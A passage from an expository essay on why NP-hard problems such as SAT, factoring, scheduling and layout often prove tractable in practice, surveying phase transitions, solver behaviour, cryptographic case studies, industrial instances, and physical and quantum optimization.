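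Gent and Walsh (1996) found that formulas in some regions were usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard. Cook and Mitchell note that improved forms of backtracking seem able to handle the hard cases. If so, the difficulty of these formulas depended on the version of backtracking used, much as pigeonhole formulas are hard for ordinary SAT solvers.

Local search does much better than DPLL on satisfiable formulas. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and picks an unsatisfied clause at random. It then flips one of that clause's variables, using a coin toss to choose between a random one and the one that leaves the most clauses satisfied. At a ratio of 4.24, WalkSAT solved about half of all formulas with 2,000 variables, in about an hour each. Only about half of such formulas are satisfiable, so it probably solved most of the satisfiable ones. DPLL was impractically slow on many formulas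 with much more than 400 variables. But WalkSAT can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so it can't certify a circuit as free of errors.

Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000), in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, also found an easy-hard-easy pattern for local search on instances generated so that all were satisfiable. The peak is therefore not just a by-product of unsatisfiable formulas.

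### Clusters, frozen variables and the overlap gap

Why formulas near the threshold are hard is less settled. Cheeseman and colleagues observed that there are many near-solutions at the boundary, which differ greatly from one another. A backtracking program can't distinguish a near-solution from a solution until it has set almost all the variables, and a program that makes small improvements gets stuck at a near-solution.

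The backbone of a formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Below the threshold, the backbone of a large random formula can't cover a fixed share of its variables. If it covered half of them, a new random three-literal clause would contradict it with probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, since each literal would have to involve a backbone variable and have the wrong sign. Adding a tiny proportion of new clauses would then almost certainly make the formula unsatisfiable, which can't happen below the threshold. At the threshold a large backbone may appear. Monasson, Zecchina and others suggested in 1999 that problems are hard if it appears suddenly and easy if it grows gradually. They supported this with formulas that mix two-literal and three-literal clauses. Zdeborová considers the idea fruitful, although the calculation behind it overlooked other important phenomena.

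One of these is clustering, in which the solutions of a random formula separate into many groups as clauses are added. Within a group, a program can get from one solution to another by changing a few variables at a time, but moving between groups requires changing many at once. Physicists calculate that clustering in random 3-SAT starts at about 3.86 clauses per variable. WalkSAT still works above that ratio, so clustering alone doesn't make formulas hard.

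Zdeborová therefore looked at frozen variables, which have the same value in all solutions of one cluster. An early wrong choice for a frozen variable rules out the whole cluster. She suggested that frozen variables are related to hardness, and tested this by designing "locked" problems. One example is a version of exact cover in which each constraint contains three variables, exactly one of which must be 1. Each variable occurs in at least two constraints. Changing one variable in a solution breaks every constraint that contains it, and repairing each of these means changing another variable, which breaks further constraints. The repairs can end only when the changes form a loop, and almost all loops in a large random network are long, so solutions are isolated from one another. Zdeborová found that locked problems are easier than random SAT to analyse mathematically, but harder to solve.

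The overlap gap property turns this picture into proofs about algorithms. The overlap of two assignments is the share of variables on which they agree. A problem has the property if, roughly, two solutions can have a high overlap or a low one, but nothing in between. The simplest argument from it has four steps:

1. Take a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time until the result is an unrelated formula.
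2. Suppose an algorithm solves every formula along the way, and that its answer changes in only a few variables when one clause changes.
3. Compare each answer with the first one. The overlap starts at 100% and ends near 50%, because answers to unrelated formulas agree only by chance.
4. The overlap moves in small steps, so at some point it must fall inside the gap. If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas in the sequence, this is impossible.

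The algorithm must therefore fail somewhere. Theorists have used such arguments against large classes of algorithms, including many forms of local search, but the proofs for random SAT need clauses much longer than three literals.

The barrier applies only to algorithms whose answers change gradually as the formula changes. In XOR-SAT, each clause specifies whether the sum of its variables must be odd or even. Random XOR-SAT has clusters, frozen variables and an overlap gap, and local search does badly on it. But its clauses are linear equations, so the elimination method taught in school solves it in about $n^3$ steps. Changing one equation can change that method's entire answer, so the barrier doesn't apply to it. An instance can therefore be easy because of algebraic structure that the arrangement of its solutions doesn't reveal.

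### Whether real designs sit near the threshold

Random instances become hard only in a narrow range of settings. This would favour the structure argument if practical problems fell in that range only by accident, but Zdeborová gives a reason why they might do so systematically. The nature of a problem fixes its constraints, while its variables usually stand for something costly, so a competitive design uses as few as possible. A school, for example, has a fixed set of lessons to schedule but pays for each classroom. If it rents the smallest number of rooms that might be enough, the timetable becomes a problem near the threshold.

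Like Impagliazzo's search for the smallest circuit, this is a reason to doubt step 4 of the structure argument. But Zdeborová only says that one may imagine it, and cites no measurements. Designers also have a reason to leave slack. If it is hard to work out whether 20 classrooms are enough, renting a 21st may cost less than finding out. How tight real designs are depends on the cost of slack, which differs between industries.

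Distance from the threshold matters less when a formula isn't random, and structure can make it easier or harder to solve. Cook and Mitchell describe an experiment by Bayardo and Schrag, who made random 3-SAT more regular by forcing every literal to occur equally often. The threshold moved to a ratio of about 3.6, and the formulas near it became significantly harder for DPLL. Cheeseman and colleagues found that networks in which some nodes have many more links than others were generally easier to colour than uniform ones. In both cases, the more uneven instances were easier. Real networks are often uneven, which is a more specific reason to expect them to be easy than the fact that they are structured.

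Barbier (2015), in *Statistical Physics and Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Sparse Linear Estimation Problems*, studies a case where an engineer can add helpful structure. The task is to reconstruct a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Depending on the noise and the number of measurements, this is typically easy, hard or impossible. In the hard range, the standard algorithm gets stuck in a wrong solution, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a small crystal forms and spreads. Barbier imitates the crystal by arranging the measurements so that one part of the signal gets extra information. The algorithm reconstructs this part first, and the solution then spreads to the rest. This is good evidence that structure can make hard instances easy, but someone had to design that structure for a known algorithm.

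### Factoring

Random formulas near the threshold are a poor source of hard instances with known solutions, because local search solves the satisfiable ones well. One-way functions are a better source, and Cook and Mitchell credit Impagliazzo with observing that any method of generating hard 3-SAT instances with known solutions also provides a one-way function.

They spell out the recipe for factoring. Take a circuit that multiplies two numbers, give each gate its own variable, and write a few clauses that force the gate to work correctly. For a gate whose output $z$ is "$x$ and $y$", the clauses are

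$$(\overline{z} \vee x) \wedge (\overline{z} \vee y) \wedge (z \vee \overline{x} \vee \overline{y})$$

A formula can encode a multiplication circuit whose output is fixed to the product of two random primes. The formula has essentially one solution, which gives the two primes. In 1997 Cook and Mitchell challenged the designers of SAT solvers to report the largest primes their programs could find this way within an hour. They expected these primes to be far smaller than the 200-bit primes that specialized factoring methods could then handle.

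Factoring methods have improved since, but slowly. In 2020 a team of six researchers factored an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by one processor core. The record length had roughly doubled in 23 years. If it keeps growing by the same number of bits per year, the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much of the internet will stay unfactored for another 65 years or so, unless someone finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer, which could factor them quickly. A laptop generates a key of this size in about a second. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that whatever a bounded process produces is easy, because the process is short and fully known, yet a large and well-funded effort has not found a practical way to factor numbers of this size.

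Keys can still be easy to break if the process that generates them is flawed. In 2012 two research teams found thousands of keys on the internet that shared a prime factor with another key, mostly because small devices such as routers had generated them with too little randomness. If two numbers share a prime, Euclid's algorithm for common divisors extracts it almost instantly. The structure argument holds in this case, because the process that produced the keys left a regularity that an algorithm could exploit.

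### Lattices

Nobody has proved that factoring random products is as hard as factoring the worst ones. Ajtai proved a result of this kind for lattices in 1996. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Finding a short vector in it can be very difficult if the basis vectors are long and nearly parallel.

Ajtai's random problem starts with a list of columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$, each made of $n$ random whole numbers between 0 and $q-1$. The task is to find small whole numbers $z_i$, not all zero, such that

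$$z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_m a_m \equiv 0 \pmod q$$

Suppose a program solves this for a reasonable share of random lists. The following steps, from a later and simpler version of the proof, then find a short vector in any lattice whatsoever:

1. Choose random displacements that are short, but long enough to spread evenly over the cells of the lattice.
2. Round the resulting positions to a grid $q$ times finer than the lattice. The coordinates of each grid point, taken modulo $q$, form a column that looks uniformly random.
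3. Give the columns to the program. The small numbers it returns combine the grid points into a point of the original lattice.
4. Cancel the positions that were rounded. What remains is a lattice vector made only of displacements and rounding errors, multiplied by small numbers, so it is short.

Because step 2 disguises any lattice as a random one, random instances are provably hard if any lattices are. The guarantee concerns approximately short vectors, and it still assumes that some lattices are hard. The lattice-based encryption that the United States standardized in 2024 also uses lattices with extra algebraic symmetry, which keeps the keys short. Its designers set the key sizes by estimating how much computation known attacks would need, so Ajtai's theorem supports the general approach more than the particular keys people use.

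### MD5 and SIKE

Several schemes that experts had designed to be hard to break turned out to be easy. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in the early 1990s, computes a 128-bit fingerprint of any file. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about $2^{64}$ attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed how to do it with far less work by choosing pairs of files whose differences cancel out inside the function. Within a few years, an ordinary computer could do it in less than a minute. But nobody has found a practical way to construct a file that matches a given fingerprint.

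SIKE, a scheme meant to protect messages against quantum computers, hides a secret path between two elliptic curves. In July 2022, while it was still under consideration as a United States standard, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. To work, the scheme publishes where the secret path sends certain points, and the attack relied on this extra information. There is no known fast way to find a path between two such curves without it.

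These failures are a reason for caution about any particular scheme. MD5 lasted more than ten years before Wang's attack, and the method behind SIKE also lasted more than ten years before it was broken, so a decade without a successful attack is only moderate evidence of hardness. The schemes in use today are the ones that survived, which makes cryptographers' success rate look higher than it was. Factoring has a better record than MD5 or SIKE, having withstood attack for about half a century.

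## Measurements on instances from industry and public administration

Researchers and cryptographers choose the recipes that generate random formulas and keys, whereas engineers meet formulas in the course of their work. According to the blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009), Ed Clarke, who had shared a Turing Award for methods that check hardware designs automatically, said with others at a workshop that SAT solvers easily handle all the instances that arise naturally in practice. This is a practitioner's version of step 3 of the structure argument. To test it, researchers have studied how solvers perform on such formulas, what the formulas have in common, and how solving time grows with their size.

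### How a SAT solver learns from conflicts

Most solvers for industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. It extends DPLL, the backtracking procedure that researchers ran on random formulas. DPLL keeps no record of why it failed, while CDCL writes the reason down as a new clause. Suppose a large formula includes these three clauses:

$$(\overline{a} \vee b) \wedge (\overline{b} \vee \overline{c} \vee d) \wedge (\overline{b} \vee \overline{c} \vee \overline{d})$$

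A CDCL solver might proceed as follows:

1. It sets $a$ to true, and the clause $(\overline{a} \vee b)$ forces $b$ to be true.
2. It sets an unrelated variable $e$ to true, and nothing follows.
3. It sets $c$ to true. One of the remaining clauses now forces $d$ to be true and the other forces it to be false.
4. It combines the two clauses that clashed. Since $d$ can't have both values, $b$ and $c$ can't both be true, so the solver adds the clause $(\overline{b} \vee \overline{c})$ to the formula.
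5. It returns to the earliest point at which the new clause forces something. This is just after step 1, where $b$ is already true and $c$ must therefore be false. The solver drops its choice for $e$.

DPLL would set $c$ to false and continue. If it later changed $e$ to false, it could set $c$ to true again and run into the same contradiction. With 50 unrelated variables in place of $e$, it could repeat the mistake up to $2^{50}$ times. Modern solvers also give priority to variables that appeared in recent conflicts, so they tend to work on one part of the formula at a time.

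Step 4 is the resolution rule from the previous section. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the learned clauses form a resolution proof of this. As Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, the length of the shortest such proof therefore sets a lower bound on CDCL's running time, however it chooses its variables. This is why these solvers fail on pigeonhole formulas. The unsatisfiable industrial formulas that solvers handle must have short resolution proofs, but it is unclear why they do and how the solvers find them.

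### Communities of variables

Engineers build circuits and programs out of modules, so the variables in the formulas that describe them may fall into groups that are only loosely connected. Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*. They turned each formula into a network by linking two variables whenever they occur in the same clause, and searched for communities, which are groups with many links inside and few to the outside. They measured modularity, the share of links that lie inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random. A network of ten equal groups with no links between them has a modularity of 0.9.

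The formulas came from the industrial part of a 2013 competition for SAT solvers. Most families scored around 0.8, whereas random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold scored between 0.15 and 0.19. This is good evidence for step 2 of the structure argument, since industrial formulas are clearly unusual among possible formulas.

The evidence for step 3 is mixed. Newsham and colleagues found in 2014 that modularity correlates with the running time of CDCL solvers. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) calls that correlation moderate. In Ansótegui and colleagues' figures, formulas that encode the DES cipher had a modularity of 0.95, higher than every other family except one of IBM's hardware checks, so clear communities don't show that a formula comes from a harmless source.

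Mull and colleagues proved that communities alone can't make SAT easy. Take any formula, however hard, and disguise it like this:

1. Add a new variable $x$, and for every pair of old variables $y$ and $z$ add the clause $(x \vee y \vee z)$. Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the formula is exactly as satisfiable as before. Every variable now has a link to every other one.
2. Make 100 copies of the result, each with its own variables.

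Each copy is a perfect community, and the combined formula has a modularity of at least 0.99. But the combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a fast algorithm for highly modular formulas would also be a fast algorithm for SAT in general.

Nobody would write such a formula in practice, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas that other researchers had designed to imitate industrial ones. Each formula's variables fall into communities, and most clauses use variables from only one community. Mull and colleagues proved that unsatisfiable formulas of this kind almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs when the number of communities is below roughly $n^{1/10}$ for $n$ variables. For a million variables that limit is about four communities, but Ansótegui and colleagues found dozens in many industrial families. For larger numbers of communities,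 Mull and colleagues have only experimental evidence.

In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021), Li, Chung and colleagues repeatedly split each community into smaller ones and recorded 49 measurements of the resulting tree, such as how many parts each community has. On 10,869 formulas, a program using these measurements identified which of five sources a formula came from about 99% of the time. Another program's predictions accounted for 83% of the variation in running times ($R^2 = 0.83$). The hierarchical measures also avoid the problem posed by Mull and colleagues' hard formulas.

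But the 10,869 formulas included random and deliberately hard ones as well as industrial ones. Some of the predictive power may come from telling these types apart, which does little to explain why one industrial formula is easier than another.

### How solving time grows

Hardware checks make it possible to compare industrial formulas with one another. To find out whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within $K$ steps, engineers write $K$ copies of its rules into one formula, link each copy to the next, and ask whether any sequence of inputs leads to the fault. Raising $K$ gives a family of longer and longer formulas about the same circuit. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, did this for 766 circuits from a benchmark collection, with $K$ up to 100, and fitted curves to the solving times:

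| Growth of solving time | Families with CDCL | Families with DPLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclear | 17 | 89 |

Clause learning nearly doubled the number of families with linear growth, but about one in five still showed exponential growth. Clarke's claim may hold at the depths engineers usually check, but a curve fitted to at most 100 points can't show what happens at greater depths. The same program translated all these formulas from engineering designs, so their origin alone doesn't explain why some are easy. One circuit showed linear growth when $K$ was even and exponential growth when it was odd.

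Zhang and colleagues then checked the usual explanations. The ratio of clauses to variables was similar in the easy and the hard families, and modularity was high in both. Treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree, did no better. Because each copy of the circuit touches only the next, an algorithm that works along the chain would take linear time in $K$ for every family, so treewidth can't explain why CDCL succeeds on some and fails on others. (Such an algorithm takes exponential time in the width, which is why engineers don't simply use it instead.)

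They also scrambled the formulas with linear growth by shuffling the order of the clauses and literals and occasionally swapping a variable with its negation. This doesn't change the logical problem, but solving took 738% longer on average, or about eight times as long. So these formulas are easy partly because the translation program happens to write them in an order that gives the solver a good initial order for its choices. An agent that met the same problem in a different notation would lose this advantage.

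Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) offer a new explanation in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. A proofdoor cuts an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks and puts a summary at each cut. The summary states what the chunks so far imply about the variables they share with the rest, and it must be strong enough to contradict the rest. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution proof of size

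$$O(n \cdot 3^{w+s} \cdot k \cdot c)$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $k$ the number of chunks and $c$ the largest number of clauses in a summary. The number $w$ measures how tangled a single chunk is, and $s$ is how many clauses of one summary a clause in the next may depend on. If $w$ and $s$ grow no faster than $\log n$, and $k$ and $c$ no faster than $n$, the bound is polynomial. It can still be very large, because $w + s = 20$ already makes the middle factor about 3.5 billion.

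Singh and colleagues show that these conditions hold for one type of formula, used to check that a circuit for adding floating-point numbers gives the same result for $x+y$ and $y+x$. This gives the structure argument modest support, because it proves that formulas from a practical design task have short proofs. The result that CDCL finds these proofs assumes an idealized solver that always makes the right choices.

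In the hardware formulas, Zhang and colleagues found that the summaries usually stayed small in families with linear growth and grew exponentially in most of the exponential families they tested. They did not examine the polynomial families. They also tested whether the solver built up the summaries in order. With one way of computing summaries, it did so in 102 of the 133 linear families and 7 of the 18 exponential families for which the test finished. This comparison is weak because the test ran out of time on another 53 exponential families.

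Proofdoors are also of limited use for predicting which formulas will be easy, because deciding whether a formula has a small one is NP-hard. They may explain why a formula was easy only after it has been solved.

Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi, who both worked on the hardware study, published a survey titled *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* in 2021. Five years later they reached much the same conclusion, writing that the gap between theory and practice "has remained a puzzle for over three decades". Singh and colleagues add that no earlier parameter both describes real formulas and guarantees short proofs.

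### Type inference in ML

A programming language gives a cleaner test of whether human design keeps instances easy, because the hard cases are easy to write down. ML, which dates from the 1970s, works out the type of every expression in a program, so programmers rarely have to state types themselves. Consider this chain of definitions:

```
let x0 = fun z -> z
let x1 = (x0, x0)
let x2 = (x1, x1)
let x3 = (x2, x2)
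```

The function `x0` returns its input unchanged, so ML gives it the type $\alpha \to \alpha$, where $\alpha$ can be anything. Each use of `x0` may involve a different type, so the pair `x1` has the type $(\alpha \to \alpha, \beta \to \beta)$, with two independent unknowns. The type of `x2` has four, and every further line doubles the number. After 31 lines, the type contains more than a billion different unknowns, and the compiler can't shorten it by reusing parts, because no two parts are the same.

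In 1990 Harry Mairson, and independently Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn, proved that ML type inference is complete for exponential time. This is stronger than NP-hardness. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so ML type inference has none either, even if P equals NP.

ML compilers nevertheless check large programs in seconds. David McAllester showed in 2003 that the time is almost linear in the length of the program if the types stay small and general-purpose definitions do not build on one another too deeply. He argued that this depth would not exceed 5 in practical programs, even those with hundreds of layers. Programmers presumably stay within these limits because they and their colleagues have to understand the types. The structure argument works here as its defenders say, because there is a specific restriction, a theorem that the restriction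 makes the problem easy, and a plausible reason why people keep to it.

The same reason doesn't apply to every language. In Apple's Swift, an operator such as `+` can stand for many different functions, and the compiler has to find a combination that fits. If `+` had 30 meanings, an expression with ten plus signs would have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. Swift programmers sometimes write a short line of arithmetic and get an error saying the compiler can't check it in reasonable time. They then split the line in two, so the hard instance doesn't appear in the finished program.

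### Repacking television stations

The United States government relied on a solver when it auctioned part of the television spectrum for mobile internet in 2016 and 2017. The Federal Communications Commission paid some stations to go off the air and moved the others into fewer channels. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which 175 broadcasters received about $10 billion.

The commission offered each station a high price to give up its licence and then lowered the offers step by step. It had to find a channel for any station that refused an offer, so before each reduction it had to know whether the station could still have one without interference between it and the stations already staying. This problem resembles graph colouring, with stations as nodes and channels as colours, and is NP-hard.

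Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown found that standard optimization programs could not reliably answer these questions at national scale. They led the work on the solver, SATFC, which translated the questions into SAT and ran eight algorithms in parallel. An automatic procedure had tuned the algorithms on simulated auctions. In simulations, SATFC answered more than 95% of the questions within the time limit of about a minute. If it ran out of time, the auction assumed the station would not fit and stopped lowering its price. A failure could therefore cost the government money, but it could not leave a station without a channel.

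Part of this success came from the process that generated the questions. Each question was whether a single station could be added to a set that already had a valid arrangement, so the solver could start from the old arrangement and repair it. This supports step 3, because the history of an instance made it easier. But solvers that didn't use that history did much worse, and the commission needed years of research to get one that used it. Stations that refused also filled up the remaining channels, so the questions moved towards the tight region where Zdeborová expected competitive designs to end up.

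### Exact tours

The largest exactly solved travelling salesman problems come from similar practical sources. One has 85,900 points, the locations a laser had to visit on a computer chip from Bell Laboratories. In 2006 a team including David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook proved that a known tour of these points was the shortest. In 2025 Cook and three colleagues did the same for a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which would take just over 178 days to walk.

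Nobody could check all the tours of 85,900 points, since there are roughly $10^{386{,}500}$ of them. The proof works by raising a lower bound until it meets the length of a known tour:

1. A heuristic finds a very good tour.
2. The program drops the requirement that a tour either uses a road or doesn't, and allows fractions such as half a road. The cheapest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour, and finding it is a linear program, the problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints.
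3. The fractional solution usually isn't a tour. The program looks for a rule that every tour satisfies and this solution breaks, adds the rule and solves again, which raises the bound.
4. When this stops helping, the program picks a road, treats "used" and "not used" as separate cases, and continues with each.

The fractional solutions typically come from the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s. It takes exponential time on contrived linear programs, yet it routinely solves programs with millions of variables. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, considers this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. Linear programming is in P, so worst-case theory was too pessimistic about the algorithm rather than the problem.

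"Easy" is the wrong word for these records, impressive as they are. The proof for the chip took about 136 years of processor time. Finding the tour took far less, and the same is true on larger maps. For a map of all 1.9 million towns and cities in the world, researchers have a tour that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest, but they haven't proved any tour to be the best. Some of the ease also comes from geometry and doesn't depend on where people put the bars. For any arrangement of $n$ points on a flat surface, there are exact algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

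### Small instances that resisted for decades

Another layout problem shows how little size has to do with difficulty. In 1972 the planners of a university hospital in Regensburg, Germany, had to assign 30 facilities to 30 locations so that people would walk as little as possible. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which asks for the assignment $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

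where $f_{ij}$ is the traffic between facilities $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the distance between the locations they get. There are about $10^{32}$ assignments, a tiny number beside the tours of the chip. The planners got a good layout from heuristics in time to build, but nobody proved which layouts were the best until 1999, 27 years later.

Travelling salesman problems are easier to solve in practice than quadratic assignment problems, largely because their lower bounds are tighter. The fractional solution to a travelling salesman problem is usually within about 1% of the best tour, so little work remains. For a well-known quadratic assignment instance with 30 facilities, the classical bound is about a quarter below the true optimum, so a program can rule out very few partial layouts early. Progress on quadratic assignment has been slow. In 2021 a Japanese and German team with access to more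 than 100,000 processor cores reported the first solution of an instance with 42 facilities from the standard library.

But one instance in that library, with 128 facilities, is easy. It comes from the design of self-testing circuits and went unsolved for years despite large amounts of computing power. In 2012 Fischetti, Monaci and Salvagnin noticed that many of its facilities were interchangeable, and by treating them as groups they solved it on one PC in a few seconds. The instance was easy to solve only once this structure had been found.

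Roughgarden suggests a way to defend the structure argument against hard cases like these. Grouping similar data points is NP-hard, yet simple programs do it well. He proposes that the problem may be hard only when the data has no meaningful groups, in which case nobody cares about the answer. This defense doesn't apply to the hospital, which needed a layout whether or not one was clearly better than the others. The planners didn't need proof that theirs was the best, so the instance was easy to solve approximately but hard to solve exactly.

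Job-shop scheduling, in which each job must pass through several machines in its own order, also has instances that stayed unsolved for decades. A 1963 textbook posed one with ten jobs and ten machines, and nobody proved a schedule for it optimal until 1989. Éric Taillard published a larger set in 1993, and some of his instances with 30 jobs and 20 machines were still open three decades later. Taillard's instances are weaker counterexamples than the hospital, because he drew the processing times at random instead of taking them from a real factory.

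The broadest collection is MIPLIB, a library of optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies and researchers contributed many of its instances from real applications. The 2017 edition has 1,065 instances, and more than a hundred of them had no proven optimal solution when it appeared. Solver developers have since solved some of these, but others remain open. The curators wanted problems that would challenge solvers, so the share of open instances doesn't estimate how often solvers fail on an ordinary company's problems. The open instances are still counterexamples to the claim that solvers easily handle every instance that arises naturally, at least if handling an instance means finding the best solution and proving it optimal.

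## Physical systems set to solve NP-hard problems

An engineer whose solver fails on an instance could instead build a physical system whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer, and let it settle. If matter reliably reached such states, NP-hardness would limit programs but not agents with a laboratory. Step 5 of the structure argument, that worst-case theorems do little to limit agents, would then hold even for instances without helpful structure.

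### Soap films

The best-known example uses the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard. It asks for the shortest network that connects a set of points and may include extra junctions. Three sides of a square with side 1 connect its corners with a total length of 3, but a network with two extra junctions inside the square needs only $1+\sqrt{3} \approx 2.73$. To solve the problem with soap, one puts pins between two parallel glass plates, dips the plates into soapy water and takes them out, which leaves a film connecting the pins. The film's energy is proportional to its area, and therefore to the length of the network, so the film with the lowest energy forms the shortest network.

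Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, built an argument on this:

1. A polynomial-time program for the Steiner tree problem would show that P equals NP.
2. Soap films solve the problem in a number of steps that grows only linearly with the number of pins.
3. The universe works like a digital computer, so an ordinary computer can reproduce what the film does with a polynomial slowdown.
4. Therefore P equals NP.

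Step 2 is the weak one. Bringsjord and Taylor defended it by induction, saying that if the film finds the shortest network for $n$ pins, it is hard to see how it could fail for $n+1$. But a film responds only to the forces at each junction. It is at rest when three sheets meet at angles of 120° at every junction, and many networks that are not the shortest also meet this condition. More pins allow more such networks, so success with a few pins is weak evidence of success with many.

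Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), tested the claim that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, after someone offered a bet online that nobody could cite an experiment in which a film failed to do so. He used two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, with copper rods as pegs, and sets of 3 to 7 points from a library of test instances. The film usually formed the shortest network with 3 or 4 pegs and did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce two different networks, and some films left a peg unconnected. A few contained a triangular bubble, which can't occur in a shortest network because removing one side would leave everything connected. Some films started in a poor arrangement and slid into a better one, which could take about ten seconds even with 4 or 5 pegs.

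Aaronson placed the pegs by hand and gave no counts, so his test is only suggestive. Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008), in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, ran a more careful test with six pins at the corners of a hexagon. If each side has length 1, the shortest network consists of five sides and has length 5. With pins 0.32 mm thick, they saw that network but also ones of length 5.20 and 5.29. With pins 0.80 mm thick, the most common film had length $1+\sqrt{19} \approx 5.36$, about 7% too long. Which network formed depended on the pins and on how the experimenters drew the plates out. They never got loops when they drew the plates gently from a bubble-free solution, so Aaronson's triangles may have come from his technique, but the overlong networks did not. Thick pins change the problem slightly, since the film attaches to a surface instead of a point, but the thinnest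 pins gave overlong networks too.

Computers are much better than soap films at finding shortest networks. A program does this instantly for six points, and researchers have computed provably shortest networks for thousands of points.

### Glasses and spin glasses

A film in a suboptimal network is in a local minimum, as is a rock in a mountain crevice that could reach the valley only by rolling uphill first. Heat can push a system over such a barrier, but the typical waiting time is roughly

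$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{B/kT}$$

where $B$ is the height of the barrier, $T$ the temperature, $k$ Boltzmann's constant, and $\tau_0$ the duration of an atomic vibration, about $10^{-12}$ seconds. If the barrier is 30 times $kT$, the wait is about ten seconds. If it is 60 times $kT$, the wait is over three million years. Cooling makes low-energy states more likely in the long run, but it also lengthens the wait. When a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to line up into a crystal, they get stuck in a disordered arrangement, a glass. Roman glass is still glass after two thousand years, although a crystal would have lower energy.

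In a spin glass, frustration creates a huge number of low-energy arrangements. Moving from one to another with lower energy can require a large group of spins to flip together, and larger groups generally have higher energy barriers. When experimenters cool a spin glass and leave it for hours, its magnetic response depends on how long they waited, because the sample is still relaxing toward equilibrium, a process no one has seen finish.

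However, slow relaxation doesn't show that the ground state is hard to compute. Barahona's theorem gives a fast algorithm for flat Ising spin glasses, yet a flat sample that changes only a few spins at a time can still get stuck above its ground state. The algorithm avoids the energy barriers because it matches up frustrated squares instead of simulating the cooling. Fast relaxation is more reliable evidence that an instance is easy, at least for a quantum computer. If a material reliably reaches its ground state quickly, a quantum computer that simulated the cooling would presumably find that state quickly too.

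### Adiabatic quantum computing

Quantum systems have another way past a barrier, because they can tunnel through it. Farhi and colleagues proposed a method based on this in 2000, adiabatic quantum computing, and tested it on exact cover. It works like this:

1. Turn the instance into an energy function $H_P$. For exact cover, each clause of three bits contributes $(x_i + x_j + x_k - 1)^2$, which is 0 if exactly one bit is 1, as the clause requires, and otherwise 1 or 4. The ground states are the solutions.
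2. Prepare the qubits, the quantum versions of bits, in the ground state of a simpler energy function $H_0$. Usually this state is an equal mixture of all $2^N$ assignments to the $N$ bits.
3. Change the energy function slowly from one to the other, following $H(s) = (1-s)H_0 + sH_P$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the qubits. If the change was slow enough, the system has stayed in the ground state throughout and the measurement gives a solution.

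How slow is slow enough depends on the minimum energy gap $\Delta_{\min}$, the smallest gap above the ground state at any point during the sweep. If the change is too fast, the system jumps to the higher state. Altshuler, Krovi and Roland (2009), in *Anderson localization casts clouds over adiabatic quantum optimization*, give the required time as

$$T \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon\, \Delta_{\min}^2}$$

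where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable probability of a jump. If the gap shrinks as $1/N$, the time grows as $N^2$, which is fast. If it shrinks as $2^{-N/10}$, the time grows as $2^{N/5}$, or about $10^{60}$ for 1,000 bits.

Farhi and colleagues simulated random instances with up to about 20 bits and found that the time seemed to grow only as $N^2$. Aaronson reports that most computer scientists distrusted such small instances, and that Farhi liked to reply that if the curve had looked exponential, nobody would have expected it to turn polynomial later. His reply fairly identifies a double standard, but larger simulations supported the sceptics. *First order phase transition in the Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm* (Young, Knysh and Smelyanskiy, 2009) studied 50 instances at each size up to 256 bits. In some of them the ground state changed abruptly partway through the sweep, which probably makes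 the gap exponentially small. The share of such instances grew with size and was just over half at 128 bits. For one 64-bit instance the gap was 0.0021, in units where a violated clause costs at least 1, so $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ is about 230,000.

### Why the gap might close

Altshuler and colleagues argued that tiny gaps are typical for large random instances:

1. Take an instance near the threshold with two solutions, A and B, that differ in $n$ bits, where $n$ is proportional to $N$.
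2. Near the end of the sweep, a small remnant of $H_0$ with strength $\lambda$ is still present. It shifts the energies of A and B by different amounts, and the difference grows as $\sqrt{N}\,\lambda^4$.
3. Add a clause that A satisfies and B violates, which raises B's energy by at most 4. At the end of the sweep, A is now lower. But if the remnant favoured B by more than 4 earlier on, B was lower then.
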